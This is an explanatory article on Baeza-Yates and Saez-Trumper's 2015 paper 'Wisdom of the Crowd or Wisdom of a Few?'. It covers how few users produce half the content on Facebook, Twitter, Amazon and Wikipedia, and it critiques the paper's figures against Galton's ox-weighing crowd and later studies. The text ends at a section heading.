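# "Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?" by Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Diego Saez-Trumper

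## The idea of a wise crowd and the question the paper asked

*Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?* (2015), by Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Diego Saez-Trumper, is a six-page computer science paper about how unevenly people contribute to the websites they use. The authors counted posts on Facebook and Twitter and film reviews on Amazon, and compared them with published figures for Wikipedia. On Facebook, Twitter and Amazon, between 2% and 7% of active users (people who posted at least once in the period studied) wrote half of the content. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper saw this as a challenge to the "wisdom of crowds", the claim that, under certain conditions, the combined judgement of many people can beat that of most individuals or of experts.

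At the time, Baeza-Yates worked at Yahoo Labs and Saez-Trumper at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, both in Barcelona. The paper appeared at the 26th ACM Conference on Hypertext and Social Media in Guzelyurt, Cyprus, held from 1 to 4 September 2015. A free copy followed on the preprint server arXiv in April 2016, when the librarian Gary Price announced it on a library news site. Baeza-Yates had already given two keynotes on the subject, *The wisdom of ad-hoc crowds* at the 2014 Hypertext conference and another at a workshop in Santiago de Chile in August 2015, three weeks before the Cyprus meeting. The one-page abstract of the second keynote, *Wisdom of Crowds or Wisdom of a Few?* (2015), has almost the same title as the paper but is a separate publication.

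Baeza-Yates is now search chief scientist at You.com and a part-time professor at KTH in Stockholm, Pompeu Fabra and the University of Chile, according to the World Academy of Sciences. Saez-Trumper is a senior research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Its task-tracking site, Wikimedia Phabricator, records his work there in February 2026.

### Why a crowd can be right

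The standard example of a wise crowd is a competition at a cattle show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote down what they thought an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards afterwards and analysed them in *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907). He discarded 13 as defective or illegible, which left 787 guesses, each from a different person. The median guess was 1,207 lb, which was 9 lb (0.8%) more than the actual weight of 1,198 lb.

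Those published numbers are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the true median was 1,208 lb and the true weight 1,197 lb, so the median was 11 lb too high. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton gave only later in reply to a reader's letter, was 1,197 lb, exactly the true weight.

Individual entrants did much worse than that. A quarter guessed below 1,162 lb and a quarter above 1,236 lb. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was about 62 lb. Some entrants were butchers and farmers who knew cattle well. Galton supposed that others relied on whatever information they had picked up and on their own fancies.

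A little algebra explains how such guesses can average out so well. Write each guess as the true weight, plus an error *b* that everybody shares, plus a private error that belongs to one person. If the private errors are independent of one another and have standard deviation σ, then for *n* people

expected squared error of the average = *b*² + σ²/*n*.

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. If σ is 62 lb and *n* is 787, private errors should move the average by only about 2 lb (62 divided by the square root of 787). So if *b* was close to zero, an exact hit took some luck, but not much.

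Adding more people does not reduce *b*. Suppose a farmer at the pen had loudly insisted that the animal was enormous, and every entrant had added 30 lb to their guess as a result. The average would have been 1,227 lb, and ten thousand more entrants who heard him would not have changed it. Galton saw the point, and remarked that the judgements were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like".

The idea reached a wide public in 2004 through the journalist James Surowiecki. Surowiecki, in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, starts from Galton's ox and adds many cases of the same kind. In one, the finance professor Jack Treynor asked a class of 56 to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. The jar held 850, the average guess was 871, and only one student came closer. Surowiecki also stressed that crowds often fail, as investors do in a stock-market bubble, and Surowiecki named four conditions that separate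 the wise ones from the rest:

- **Diversity of opinion:** each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of the known facts.
- **Independence:** the opinions of the people around them do not determine what people think.
- **Decentralisation:** people can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
- **Aggregation:** some mechanism turns the private judgements into a collective decision.

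Diversity and independence matter most for the algebra above. People who read the same newspaper or copy one another tend to make the same mistakes, which end up in *b*. In Plymouth, Galton aggregated the guesses from a pile of cards. Surowiecki's list doesn't include equal participation, and one of his examples, the stock market, gives more weight to opinions with more money behind them.

### From one card each to a thousand clicks

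Surowiecki thought the Internet was "tailor-made for the wisdom of crowds" because nobody was in charge of it and it held many different voices, "with no one voice being loud enough to drown out others". His example was rating systems, including the book ratings on the bookseller's site where the essay appeared.

Web companies and researchers extended the idea beyond ratings. According to Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper, they came to treat whatever users leave behind as the crowd's knowledge, whether users supply it directly by writing or indirectly by clicking. The paper's main example is search engines. If people who type two quite different queries keep clicking on the same results, the queries probably mean similar things, and a program can detect this from the search log. Baeza-Yates had helped develop such methods in 2007. On this view, more data is better because every extra post or click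 might contain something to discover.

But Galton counted one guess per person, whereas a log can hold many events from the same person. Suppose that one of the 787 entrants had handed in a thousand identical cards. That person would have supplied 56% of the 1,786 cards, so the median would be their guess, whatever the other 786 people had written. The mean would be distorted a little less. If the repeated guess was 62 lb too high and the rest were right on average, the mean would be about 35 lb too high. Galton preferred the median on the principle of "one vote one value", which the repeated cards would violate.

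A steward at a cattle show would presumably have thrown away one person's extra cards, but someone who posts many times on a website is an active user. An online shop can partly prevent this problem by allowing each account one review per product, so that nobody outvotes the other reviewers of a particular film. But the same reviewer can still write about a thousand films, and anyone who collects all the reviews to learn what people think of films, or how they write about them, counts that reviewer a thousand times.

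How often this happens depends on how activity is spread over users. On most sites the spread roughly follows a power law, in which the number of people at each activity level falls as a fixed power of that level. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper give an exponent of 2.1 for tweets per user in their 2009 data, so the number of people falls by a factor of about 126 (10 to the power 2.1) when activity rises tenfold. If a million people tweeted exactly once, around 7,900 would have tweeted exactly ten times and around 63 exactly a hundred times.

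Heavy users can still produce much of the text, because there are many more high levels of posting than low ones. If the power law holds over the whole range, people who posted between 100 and 200 times are only about 12.6 times rarer than people who posted between 10 and 20 times, since their range is ten times as wide. Each of them wrote ten times as much, so together they produced about 80% as much text as the larger group. The same ratios hold between them and people who posted between 1,000 and 2,000 times. Real data follow such a curve only approximately, and Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper write that the Twitter distribution "can be approximated by" a power law. For posts on Facebook they report a lower exponent, 1.58, at which people who post ten times as much are only about 38 times rarer.

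### What was already known

This was already known in 2015. People who ran online communities had been quoting the "1% rule" since 2006. The bloggers Ben McConnell and Jackie Huba gave that name to the rule of thumb that for every person who creates something on a site, about 99 only look. A popular variant, 90–9–1, adds a middle group of 9% who edit or comment. The rule describes single communities. Someone who never posts on one site may post daily on another, and BBC research from 2012 classed only 23% of the population as purely passive. The rule also doesn't specify how evenly those who post share the work, which one needs to know to judge the crowd behind a dataset.

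That question had become a public argument about Wikipedia. Jimmy Wales, its founder, held that a small core of users did most of the work, and cited a December 2004 count in which 2.5% of registered users had made half of the edits. In 2006 the programmer Aaron Swartz looked at a handful of articles and concluded instead that occasional visitors had written much of the text and the core mostly tidied it.

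Kittur, Chi and colleagues, in *Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd*, tested this on the full history of the English Wikipedia up to July 2006, more than 58 million revisions. They followed the administrators, 967 trusted editors with an average of 12,280 edits each. The administrators' share of all edits peaked at 59% in late 2002 and had dropped to 10% by 2006. It dropped because the number of people with fewer than 100 edits grew much faster, not because the administrators slowed down. The same happened on the bookmarking site del.icio.us, where the share of the heaviest users fell from 78% to 27%.

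The researchers point out that part of this fall, which seems to favour the crowd, is an artefact. Someone who joined in early 2006 and later became an administrator would not yet have been one by July, so their edits still counted as an ordinary user's. Counting words instead of edits also changes the result. The administrators' share of words held at about 30% through 2005, while their share of edits fell from 30% to 10%. Editors with more than 10,000 edits also added 1.81 words for every word they removed, compared with 0.86 for those with under 100, which is hard to reconcile with Swartz's account.

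Wales's figure and the falling share of the administrators can both be true, because they measure different things. When a site grows tenfold, a fixed group of a thousand veterans is bound to make a smaller share of the edits. But the most active 2.5% of users also grows tenfold, and may still make half of them. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper later chose a percentage-based measure like Wales's. It is a pity that they do not cite this paper, the best evidence of the period on how the balance between heavy and light users shifts as a site grows.

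*Who Says What to Whom on Twitter* (2011), by Shaomei Wu, Jake Hofman, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, also at Yahoo, used the lists that Twitter users make of one another's accounts to sort people into "elite" and "ordinary". It found that 20,000 elite users accounted for half of the web links that people consumed. Nieman Lab quoted its summary: "Roughly 0.05% of the population accounts for almost half of all attention." (Slides by Baeza-Yates (2016) put the group at 50,000, but 0.05% of the roughly 42 million accounts on Twitter in 2009 is about 21,000, so the smaller number fits.) Because the finding counts links consumed, a link that goes out to a million followers weighs far more than one that goes out to ten, and an account could belong to this elite by having a huge audience while posting rather little.

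### What the new paper set out to add

In the 2016 slides, Baeza-Yates presents the Hypertext paper as a continuation of that Twitter result, with four datasets instead of one. The paper also changes the question from who gets read to who writes. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper acknowledge that a few people do a lot while most do nothing, but they complain that few studies had described the active minority in any detail.

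Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper use a single definition that works on any site. They rank the active users by how much they posted and add them to a group, starting from the top, until the group has produced half of the content. The paper calls these people "wise users", which is an odd name because the definition measures only how much they posted; "top contributors" is more neutral. The definition relies on the paper's explicit assumption that each post is one unit of content and that total activity is proportional to the wisdom of the crowd.

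After defining the group, Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper asked whether the same people stay in it from one period to the next, and whether its members have closer links to each other than to everyone else. The second question bears on Surowiecki's conditions, because people who follow each other may also pick up each other's errors. They also asked how much content nobody but its author ever sees, which they named the "digital desert". Because posting often doesn't show that someone's contributions are useful, they used Amazon, where readers vote on whether a review helped them, to check whether the top contributors also wrote most of the useful reviews.

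## How few users wrote half of the content

Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper applied their ranking procedure to Facebook, Twitter and Amazon, each over a chosen period. The paper's main percentages are the share of active users who were top contributors, the busiest people who together wrote half of the content.

Suppose that ten people write 100 posts, with counts of 35, 20, 15, 10, 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The first two people wrote 55 of the posts, so they are the top contributors and make up 20% of active users. If all ten had posted equally often, it would have taken five of them, or 50%, to write half of the posts. A lower percentage means that a smaller share of users wrote half of the content.

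The authors call the 50% cutoff "arbitrary" and expect similar results from other cutoffs, because all the distributions resemble power laws. The general picture does hold, but the size of the group depends on the cutoff. In the example, a cutoff of 80% would double the group to four people.

Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper also considered weighting posts by length but decided that it would change little, since a tweet could have at most 140 characters. This is a good reason for Twitter but a weaker one for Amazon, where reviews can range from a sentence to an essay.

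### The four datasets

The Facebook data come from the New Orleans regional network, one of the geographic groups that the site had until August 2009. They cover 876,993 messages that 39,986 people with public profiles wrote on each other's profile pages ("walls") between 14 September 2004 and 22 January 2009. The analysis leaves out the first two years because they had too few posts. From 2006 to 2008, 6.8% of active users (2,591 of 38,144) wrote half of the posts.

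The paper's table of Facebook data has its column headings swapped, so it seems to list 876,000 users and 39,000 posts. The row for 2006 to 2008 also looks wrong. It lists 18,000 users instead of the 38,144 in the results, and its 448,000 posts would leave almost half of the total for the two discarded years and the first three weeks of 2009.

The Twitter data are much better. They include almost every tweet from 1 March to 31 May 2009, about 440 million, by 12.2 million active users. Half of the tweets came from 294,230 users, or 2.4%. These users averaged about 750 tweets over the three months, or eight a day, while everyone else averaged one every five days. The collection included only each account's latest 3,200 tweets, but only 167 accounts had exceeded that limit.

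The paper's Amazon dataset contains almost 8 million film reviews, written by 889,176 people from 1997 to 2012. About 4% of these people, or some 35,600, wrote half of the reviews. They averaged roughly 110 reviews each, while the other reviewers averaged fewer than five.

For Wikipedia, Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper took two figures for the English edition instead of running the procedure, citing Rutherford's 2014 article *The few who write Wikipedia*, from the site's volunteer-written newspaper. The 10,000 most active editors made 33% of all edits, and 2,005 people created half of the nearly 4.5 million articles. The second figure fits with Rutherford's statement that 3,000 people had created 55% of the articles.

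Rutherford found that the 10,000 editors and more than 850 bots (programs that edit automatically) together made 45% of edits, and that the bots made 12%. The remaining 33% is the editors' share of all edits, including those by bots, and should be corrected to 37.5% to give their share of edits by people.

A bigger difficulty is that Wikipedia edits vary in size, from a moved comma to a new chapter. Chhabra and Iyengar, in *Who Writes Wikipedia?*, studied the 100 most-edited articles. In the article on George W. Bush, the person who contributed the most words to the final version had made a single edit. The correlation between a person's edits and the words they contributed was only about 0.2. One reader who commented on Rutherford's article had written more than 80 articles with fewer than 2,000 edits, by drafting each one offline and pasting it in. Counting who created an article has a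 similar flaw, since the creator may have written one line that others expanded. So neither Wikipedia figure measures who wrote half of the text.

### Why a longer period gives a smaller share

The 2.4% for Twitter is the result for three months. The authors also ran the count on shorter periods, with quite different results:

| Period | Active users | Top contributors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
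| 1 week | 3,979,668 | 231,620 | 5.8% |
| 3 weeks | 6,415,867 | 254,616 | 4.0% |
| 1 month | 6,943,311 | 256,663 | 3.7% |
| 3 months | 12,183,943 | 294,230 | 2.4% |

Extending the period from one week to three months tripled the number of active users but increased the number of top contributors by only 27%. The first week already includes everyone who tweets daily but probably misses someone who tweets once a season, so the longer period adds mostly light users. They write very little, but counting them lowers the percentage of users who are top contributors.

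The share can fall this way even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose ten people tweet once a day, and 120 others each tweet once in twelve weeks, ten of them in each week. Any one week has 20 active users and 80 tweets, and it takes six of the daily tweeters, or 30% of active users, to reach half of the tweets. The full twelve weeks have 130 active users and 960 tweets, and it still takes six daily tweeters to reach half, but they are 4.6% of active users.

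The paper's statement that over a longer period "a smaller group of users produced most of the content" is therefore misleading, because the group got slightly larger and only its share of active users shrank. Most of the increase in active users comes from the length of the period. Twitter was also growing fast that spring, from 28 million to 42 million accounts, but in the first three weeks of May the number of accounts rose by about 5% while the number of active users rose by 61%.

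The two are harder to separate on Facebook. The share fell from 11.8% in 2006 to 8.7% over two years and 6.8% over three. But the number of top contributors nearly tripled, from 906 to 2,591, which suggests that the network was growing quickly. The paper's description of the absolute number as "pretty stable" is fair for Twitter but not for Facebook.

### Active users or all accounts

The result also depends on who counts as a user. Only 29% of Twitter's 42 million accounts tweeted in those three months, so the same 294,230 people are 2.4% of active users but about 0.7% of all accounts. In New Orleans, the share falls from 6.8% to 4.1% if one counts all 63,731 people in the friendship data. Amazon's 4% can't be recalculated this way because the dataset contains only people who wrote a review.

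Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper note that percentages of the whole population would be "more striking", but they sensibly count only active users in their own three datasets. Silent accounts include devoted readers, but also people who signed up once and never came back, and a site can have any number of those.

For Wikipedia, Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper had to use the 20.8 million registered accounts. The top 10,000 editors are 0.05% of these (the paper gives 0.04%). In a comment on Rutherford's article, Denny Vrandečić called the 20 million a "red herring" and guessed that ten to a hundred times fewer people had contributed lasting content. If he was right, the 10,000 were between 0.5% and 5% of actual contributors, and at the upper end Wikipedia would look much like the other sites.

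### Which platforms can be compared

Half of Twitter's content came from a smaller share of active users than half of Facebook's or Amazon's. Twitter's place in this ranking is sound even though the periods differ, because its period was by far the shortest and a longer one would probably have lowered its percentage further. We can't tell whether Facebook or Amazon was more concentrated, because Facebook's 6.8% covers three years and Amazon's 4% covers fifteen.

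Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper find the three percentages similar, though they range from 2% to 7%, and take this as a sign that people produce content in comparable ways on the three sites. But Twitter's percentage alone varies across most of that range, depending on whether one looks at a week or three months, so the similarity could easily come from the choice of dates. They also write that the bias "seems to be even worse" on Wikipedia. That may be right, but it can't be established by taking a third of edits over thirteen years and dividing by registered accounts.

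The size of a site matters too. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, counted comments in some 200,000 active Reddit forums for each month of 2021. In some small forums, 40% of the commenters wrote 60% of the comments, while in large ones 20% or fewer often wrote that share. To test whether this was only because large forums are more likely to include a rare, very heavy user, the researchers simulated forums of all sizes with randomly assigned users. The simulated forums did not show this difference. Bots may account for some of the pattern, since a few accounts commented far more than a person could. If size has the same effect on other sites, part of the gap between Twitter, with 12.2 million active users, and the New Orleans sample, with 38,000, comes from size rather than from how the two sites work.

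### Later measurements

Researchers have measured concentration many times since, but they have seldom reported what share of users wrote half of the content. They more often report how much the top 10%, 20% or 25% wrote. A figure like "the top 10% wrote 80%" can't be converted exactly into one like "2% wrote half" without the full distribution.

One can still work out an upper limit on the share of users who wrote half of the content. Suppose the top 10% of users wrote 80% of the posts. The busiest five-eighths of that group must have written at least five-eighths of the group's posts. Five-eighths of 80% is 50%, so half of all posts came from at most 6.25% of users. In general, if the top *p*% wrote *s*% of the content, and *s* is at least 50, half of the content came from at most *p* × 50/*s* percent of users.

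The survey organisation Pew has followed Twitter for years by asking a representative panel of American adults for their account names. Pew Research Center (2019) reported the 80% just mentioned. Pew's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* covers 917 public accounts over three months of 2021, and its *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site* (2023) covers the months after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. All three reports calculate their percentages among all users, including those who never tweet. In 2021 the median user in the bottom 75% posted no tweets a month. Pew also counted retweets. Only 14% of the posts by the top quarter were original tweets, so much of the measured output was other people's text.

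*How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (Bestvater, 2024) examined the accounts of 869 adults who had taken part in a Pew survey in August 2023. The top quarter of users had made 98% of the public videos. But only 40% of users had posted any public videos, so the top quarter included more than 60% of everyone who had posted one. The 98% figure mainly reflects how many users only watch.

Studies that leave out silent users are closer to the 2015 paper. Machado and colleagues found that about half of the people who commented on Reddit in a given month did so only once. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) counts only people who had written a Community Note, a short text in which volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) add context to a post. *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses all 781 million edits to English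 Wikipedia articles up to January 2025 and singles out editors with more than 1,000 edits.

| Source | People and period | Published figure | Half needed at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults on Twitter, 2019 report | 10% wrote 80% | 6.3% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults on Twitter, June to September 2021 | 25% wrote 97% | 12.9% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults on Twitter, October 2022 to April 2023 | 20% wrote 98% | 10.2% |
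| Bestvater | US adults on TikTok, up to 2023 | 25% made 98% | 12.8% |
| Machado and colleagues | Reddit commenters, single months of 2021 | 20% wrote 84% | 11.9% |
| *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* | Authors of Community Notes on X | 10% wrote 58% | 8.6% |
| Seo and colleagues | English Wikipedia editors, up to January 2025 | 0.08% made 61% | 0.07% |

The limits for Twitter, TikTok and Reddit are compatible with the old figures of 2% to 7%, but they are too loose to show whether concentration has risen or fallen since 2009. Pew's samples are so small that they could hardly detect a change. In 2009 the top contributors were 0.7% of Twitter accounts, which would be about six accounts in a sample of 917.

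A cut-off at 20% or 25% also hides how unevenly the most active users contribute. In news comments, *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) compared groups of commenters with what each would have written under equal participation, and the top 1% deviated by far more than the groups just below them. For Community Notes, the top 1% wrote 28% of the notes. Nobody outside that group wrote more than anyone in it, so writing half of the notes took at least 1.8% of contributors. The true figure is between 1.8% and 8.6%, a range that includes Twitter's 2.4%.

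Wikipedia is the exception, with a limit far below the 2015 paper's percentages for Facebook, Twitter and Amazon. This supports the authors' suspicion that Wikipedia is more concentrated. The denominator, everyone who ever edited an article, is also better than theirs. But the count covers 24 years, includes bots, and treats each IP address of an anonymous visitor as a separate editor, so one person can appear many times as a light user. All of this lowers the percentage.

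The imbalance remains even without bots. *Teams without teams* (2026) covers 10.4 million edits that 1.9 million human editors made to English Wikipedia's medical articles. About two-thirds of these editors made a single edit and more than 90% made five or fewer, so the remaining editors, fewer than 10%, made over half of the edits.

Seeing a trend requires comparing periods of the same length. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) measured each month of English Wikipedia separately from 2001 to July 2025. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody edits equally often and approaches 1 if one person makes all the edits. For articles, the coefficient peaked at about 0.94 in 2002 and has stayed near 0.8 since 2005. However, the share of article edits made by the most active 1% of each month's editors has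 grown over the site's history.

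## Does a small group of authors make the crowd less wise?

Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper conclude that their results undermine independence and diversity, two of Surowiecki's conditions for a wise crowd. They argue that the same few people keep writing most of the content and have close links to one another, so their judgements are not independent. Many other users write nothing or write posts that nobody reads, so the crowd is less diverse than it looks. A few people also write most of the useful contributions.

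Having few authors does not by itself violate independence. If only 50 visitors had filled in cards at Plymouth, their guesses would have been just as independent as those of the 787. Heavy posting does make the crowd smaller than it looks, but that reduction can be calculated. Evidence on independence has to come from the other two claims, that the top contributors stay the same and that they have close links.

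### Do the same people stay at the top?

On Facebook, 653 of the 906 top contributors of 2006 (72%) were still top contributors when Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper counted all three years together. On Twitter, 83% of the top contributors in the first week of May 2009 were still top contributors when the count covered three weeks.

Some of this persistence is built in, because the periods are cumulative, so the three-week count includes the first week's tweets. The top contributors over three weeks averaged about 277 tweets each (half of 141 million tweets, divided by 254,616 people), so anyone who posted 277 times in the first week stayed in the group even if they never tweeted again. Comparing the first week with the third week alone would have been better. The paper also gives monthly figures, in which 66% of the top contributors in the second month were also top contributors in the first,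 but it doesn't make clear whether those months are separate or cumulative.

The 72% figure also overstates how stable the Facebook group was. The 653 people who remained were only a quarter of the top contributors for the whole period, because the group grew so much. "Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?" says that most top contributors had "always been in this group", which is true of Twitter over its three weeks (76%) but not of Facebook.

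Persistence matters because it means that collecting data for longer brings in few new people. If the same users write half of the posts every month, their errors will average out hardly any better over a year than over a month. But even perfect persistence wouldn't make one person's opinion depend on another's.

A stable core may also do better work. Matei, Abu Jabal and Bertino (2018), in *Social-collaborative determinants of content quality in online knowledge production systems*, tracked Wikipedia and the programmers' question site Stack Overflow week by week. On Wikipedia, quality rose as the work became more concentrated and, once the site had matured, also rose with the persistence of the top contributors. On Stack Overflow, quality was highest at particular levels of concentration and persistence, and lower above or below them. These are correlations, and Wikipedia may have improved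 over time for other reasons, but they don't support the idea that a persistent elite is bad in itself.

### Do the top contributors form a clique?

Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper measured how closely a group is connected by dividing the number of links inside it by the number possible if everyone linked to everyone else. On Twitter, this density was 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ among top contributors, about 15 times the density of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ among all active users. The researchers call the top contributors "a highly connected elite".

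But popular accounts will have more links to one another even if heavy users don't prefer to follow each other. Top contributors had 1,723.5 followers on average, compared with 112.6 for all active users, which is also a ratio of about 15. So their larger followings alone predict the density that the paper reports. If top contributors also followed more accounts than average, as seems likely, the predicted density would be higher still. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but it includes all of the numbers. The same numbers imply that top contributors are not a tightly connected group, since a typical one followed only about 21 of the 294,229 others.

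On Facebook the paper reports a far bigger gap, with top contributors "five orders of magnitude more cohesive than the rest". This figure depends on a density of 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ among the other users, which must be an error because it would mean fewer than 80 friendships among 35,553 people who had 29 friends each on average.

One can work out a minimum for the correct figure from the rest of the same table:

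- The density for all active users, 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, implies about 276,000 friendships among 38,144 people.
- About 32,500 of these were between two top contributors.
- Top contributors had 100.5 friends each, so they had at most about 195,000 friendships with other users.
- At least 48,600 friendships therefore remain among the other users, which is a density of about 8 × 10⁻⁵.

The density among top contributors was 9.7 × 10⁻³, so the gap is at most about two orders of magnitude. Some of that again comes from popularity. Facebook friendships are mutual, so density should rise with the square of the number of friends. Top contributors had about 2.9 times as many friends as the average active user, which predicts a density 8.7 times the average. The actual density was about 25 times the average, so there seems to be some real clustering on Facebook, by a factor of roughly three. This isn't very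 surprising, since the posts in this dataset were messages on other people's profile pages.

### Do links make people copy each other?

A link only gives people a chance to influence each other. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) found that whether influence harms a crowd depends on what people see. The study used 1,000 questions in 50 subjects and about 510,000 answers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,707 people to answer alone or after seeing the crowd's answer so far, the three latest answers, or three answers from the most confident people.

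Seeing the consensus made the crowd less accurate, while seeing recent or confident answers made no significant difference. On questions with numerical answers, the crowd beat 66% of individuals on average when people worked alone and 63% when they saw the consensus. The drop came mostly from cases where the first three answers happened to be poor, because later people anchored on those answers and the crowd's accuracy did not recover.

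The harmful condition resembles a typical rating site, where visitors see the average score before adding their own. This is a good reason to doubt that Amazon reviews are independent, but it applies equally to people who write one review and people who write a hundred. Communication can also help. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that the combined answers of a few small discussion groups can be more accurate than those of a large crowd.

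### Posts that nobody reads

The digital desert is part of the authors' case against diversity. On Twitter, 20.58% of the less active users had no followers at all, compared with 0.06% of top contributors, and the tweets of all these people made up 1.11% of the total. This is a lower bound, because many tweets go unread even though their author has followers. (A stranger could have found some of the 1.11% through a search, but Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper think such tweets were unlikely to rank high.)

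Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper examined the 1,350,554 Wikipedia articles that people had added or edited in May 2014 and found that 31% had no visits in June. This is an upper bound on the share of these articles that nobody reads, because an article with no visits in June may be read in July. The bound isn't strict, because the visits include bots, and one bot visit was enough to remove an article from the 31%.

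The 1% is a minimum for tweets and the 31% is a rough maximum for encyclopaedia articles, so they are not the two ends of one range. Both would be correct if 60% of tweets went unread and nearly every article was eventually read. Baeza-Yates later treated them as a range, guessing that the true figure for the web lay in the lower half.

The people in Twitter's desert contributed little anyway. About 2.4 million of the less active users had no followers, and they averaged two tweets over the three months, compared with about 18 for less active users overall. Many were presumably just trying out the site.

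It's also unclear why an unread post should count as lost to the crowd. Visitors at Plymouth didn't need to read each other's cards, because Galton collected them, and it was probably better that they didn't. Similarly, a program that analyses every tweet will include those nobody reads. The digital desert reduces diversity only where other users do the aggregating, for example by passing on what they like. People who never post are a bigger loss, because no method of aggregation can recover what they didn't write.

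### Who wrote the useful reviews?

Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper tested whether most useful Amazon reviews come from the many people who each write little. They counted a review as useful if at least one reader had marked it helpful. By this standard, 64% of reviews were useful, and 66% of reviewers had written at least one useful review. But 2.5% of reviewers wrote half of the useful reviews, and all of them were among the 4% who wrote half of all reviews.

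"Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?" presents this as a further sign of inequality, but it may be a point in favour of the top contributors. If readers had found 64% of each reviewer's reviews helpful, about 4% of reviewers would still have written half of the helpful ones. The fall to 2.5% means that some of the busiest reviewers had a larger share of their reviews rated helpful than the rest did. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that quality is spread almost equally among users.

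However, a better success rate doesn't necessarily mean better reviews. A review needs only one vote to succeed, and it is more likely to get one if more people see it. *Is the crowd's wisdom biased?* (2009) reports that Amazon also gave prolific reviewers badges such as "Top 500 reviewer", which appeared wherever their names did. These badges could easily have attracted readers and votes.

Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper also looked for a measure of quality that would work on sites without such votes. They combined each person's reviews and calculated the Shannon entropy of the text, which is low if the same few words recur and high if the wording is varied. Entropy had a rank correlation of 0.43 with helpfulness and 0.32 with activity (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). Beyond a certain level, helpfulness stopped rising with entropy.

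Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper expect people with higher entropy to be "adding more wisdom". A cautious reader might not put much weight on a correlation of 0.43 here. Entropy is also a flawed measure because it tends to rise with the amount of text, so someone with a hundred reviews will usually score higher than someone with one, even if they write in the same way.

### Were the busiest reviewers paid?

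Baeza-Yates later found it implausible that 4% of people would voluntarily write half of Amazon's reviews, and suspected another cause. He saw Amazon's legal campaign against paid fake reviews as confirmation. The campaign began in October 2015, a month after the Hypertext conference, and Amazon went on to sue almost 1,000 people.

The lawsuits show that fake reviews existed, but not who wrote the reviews in this dataset. The dataset ends in 2012, three years before the campaign, and has about 35,600 top contributors. Paid reviewing might make reviews look more evenly distributed among authors, if the writers used many accounts and posted only one or two reviews from each.

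When most people write one review and stop, a few enthusiasts can also write half of the total without being paid. *Is the crowd's wisdom biased?* examined 379,651 Amazon film reviews collected in March 2008 and found that 58% of reviewers had written only one, while anyone with more than seven was in the top 5%. On BookCrossing, a site where people leave books in public places for strangers to find, 56% of users had rated only one book and the top 5% had each rated more than 30. Twitter's distribution is more unequal than Amazon's, and it can be explained without fake reviews. The hunch may still be right about some of the 35,600, but testing it would require identifying the fake accounts and repeating the count without them.

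### How large is the crowd, really?

Suppose that all of one person's posts share that person's error, and write *w* for the number of posts by each person. The effective number of contributors is

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²,

that is, the square of the total number of posts, divided by the sum of everybody's squared post counts. It gives the number of equally active people whose private errors would average out just as well. It takes the place of *n* in the formula for Galton's crowd. If everyone posts equally often, it is simply the number of people.

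The effective number can be much smaller than the actual number of people. In the earlier example, where one visitor hands in a thousand cards and 786 others hand in one each, it is 1,786² divided by 1,000,786, or about 3.

The 2015 paper doesn't include this measure, but its percentages let us estimate it. If 24 of 1,000 users write half of the posts, as on Twitter, and posts are spread evenly among those 24 and evenly among the other 976, the effective number is about 94. With Galton's spread of 62 lb, private errors would then typically move the average by 6.4 lb, compared with 2 lb if all 1,000 users posted equally often.

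But Twitter had 12.2 million active users, not 1,000, and the same calculation gives an effective number of about 1.15 million. That is a maximum, because people within each group did not post equally often. The minimum is 137,500, which is 440 million tweets divided by 3,200, since the dataset has no more than 3,200 tweets from any account. Even at that minimum, private errors would move the average by less than a fifth of a pound. For Facebook the maximum is about 9,700, and the published figures don't give a useful minimum.

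So when the crowd is this large, concentration does little harm just by making it effectively smaller. It could matter a lot for a single topic or film, which may have far fewer authors. The main danger is that the small group differs from the rest of the crowd, since more data of the same kind will not remove an error the group shares.

There is evidence that heavy users differ from other users. Lorince, Zorowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Wisdom of the Few?*, studied three sites where users label content with tags, and found that the most prolific taggers were more likely to label unpopular items and used different terms. *Is the crowd's wisdom biased?* found a similar pattern on BookCrossing, where the top 5% mostly rated obscure books. Their choices are a poor guide to what most people read, but they may well know more about obscure books than anyone else, and neither result shows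 that the heavy users were wrong.

### Small crowds that beat large ones

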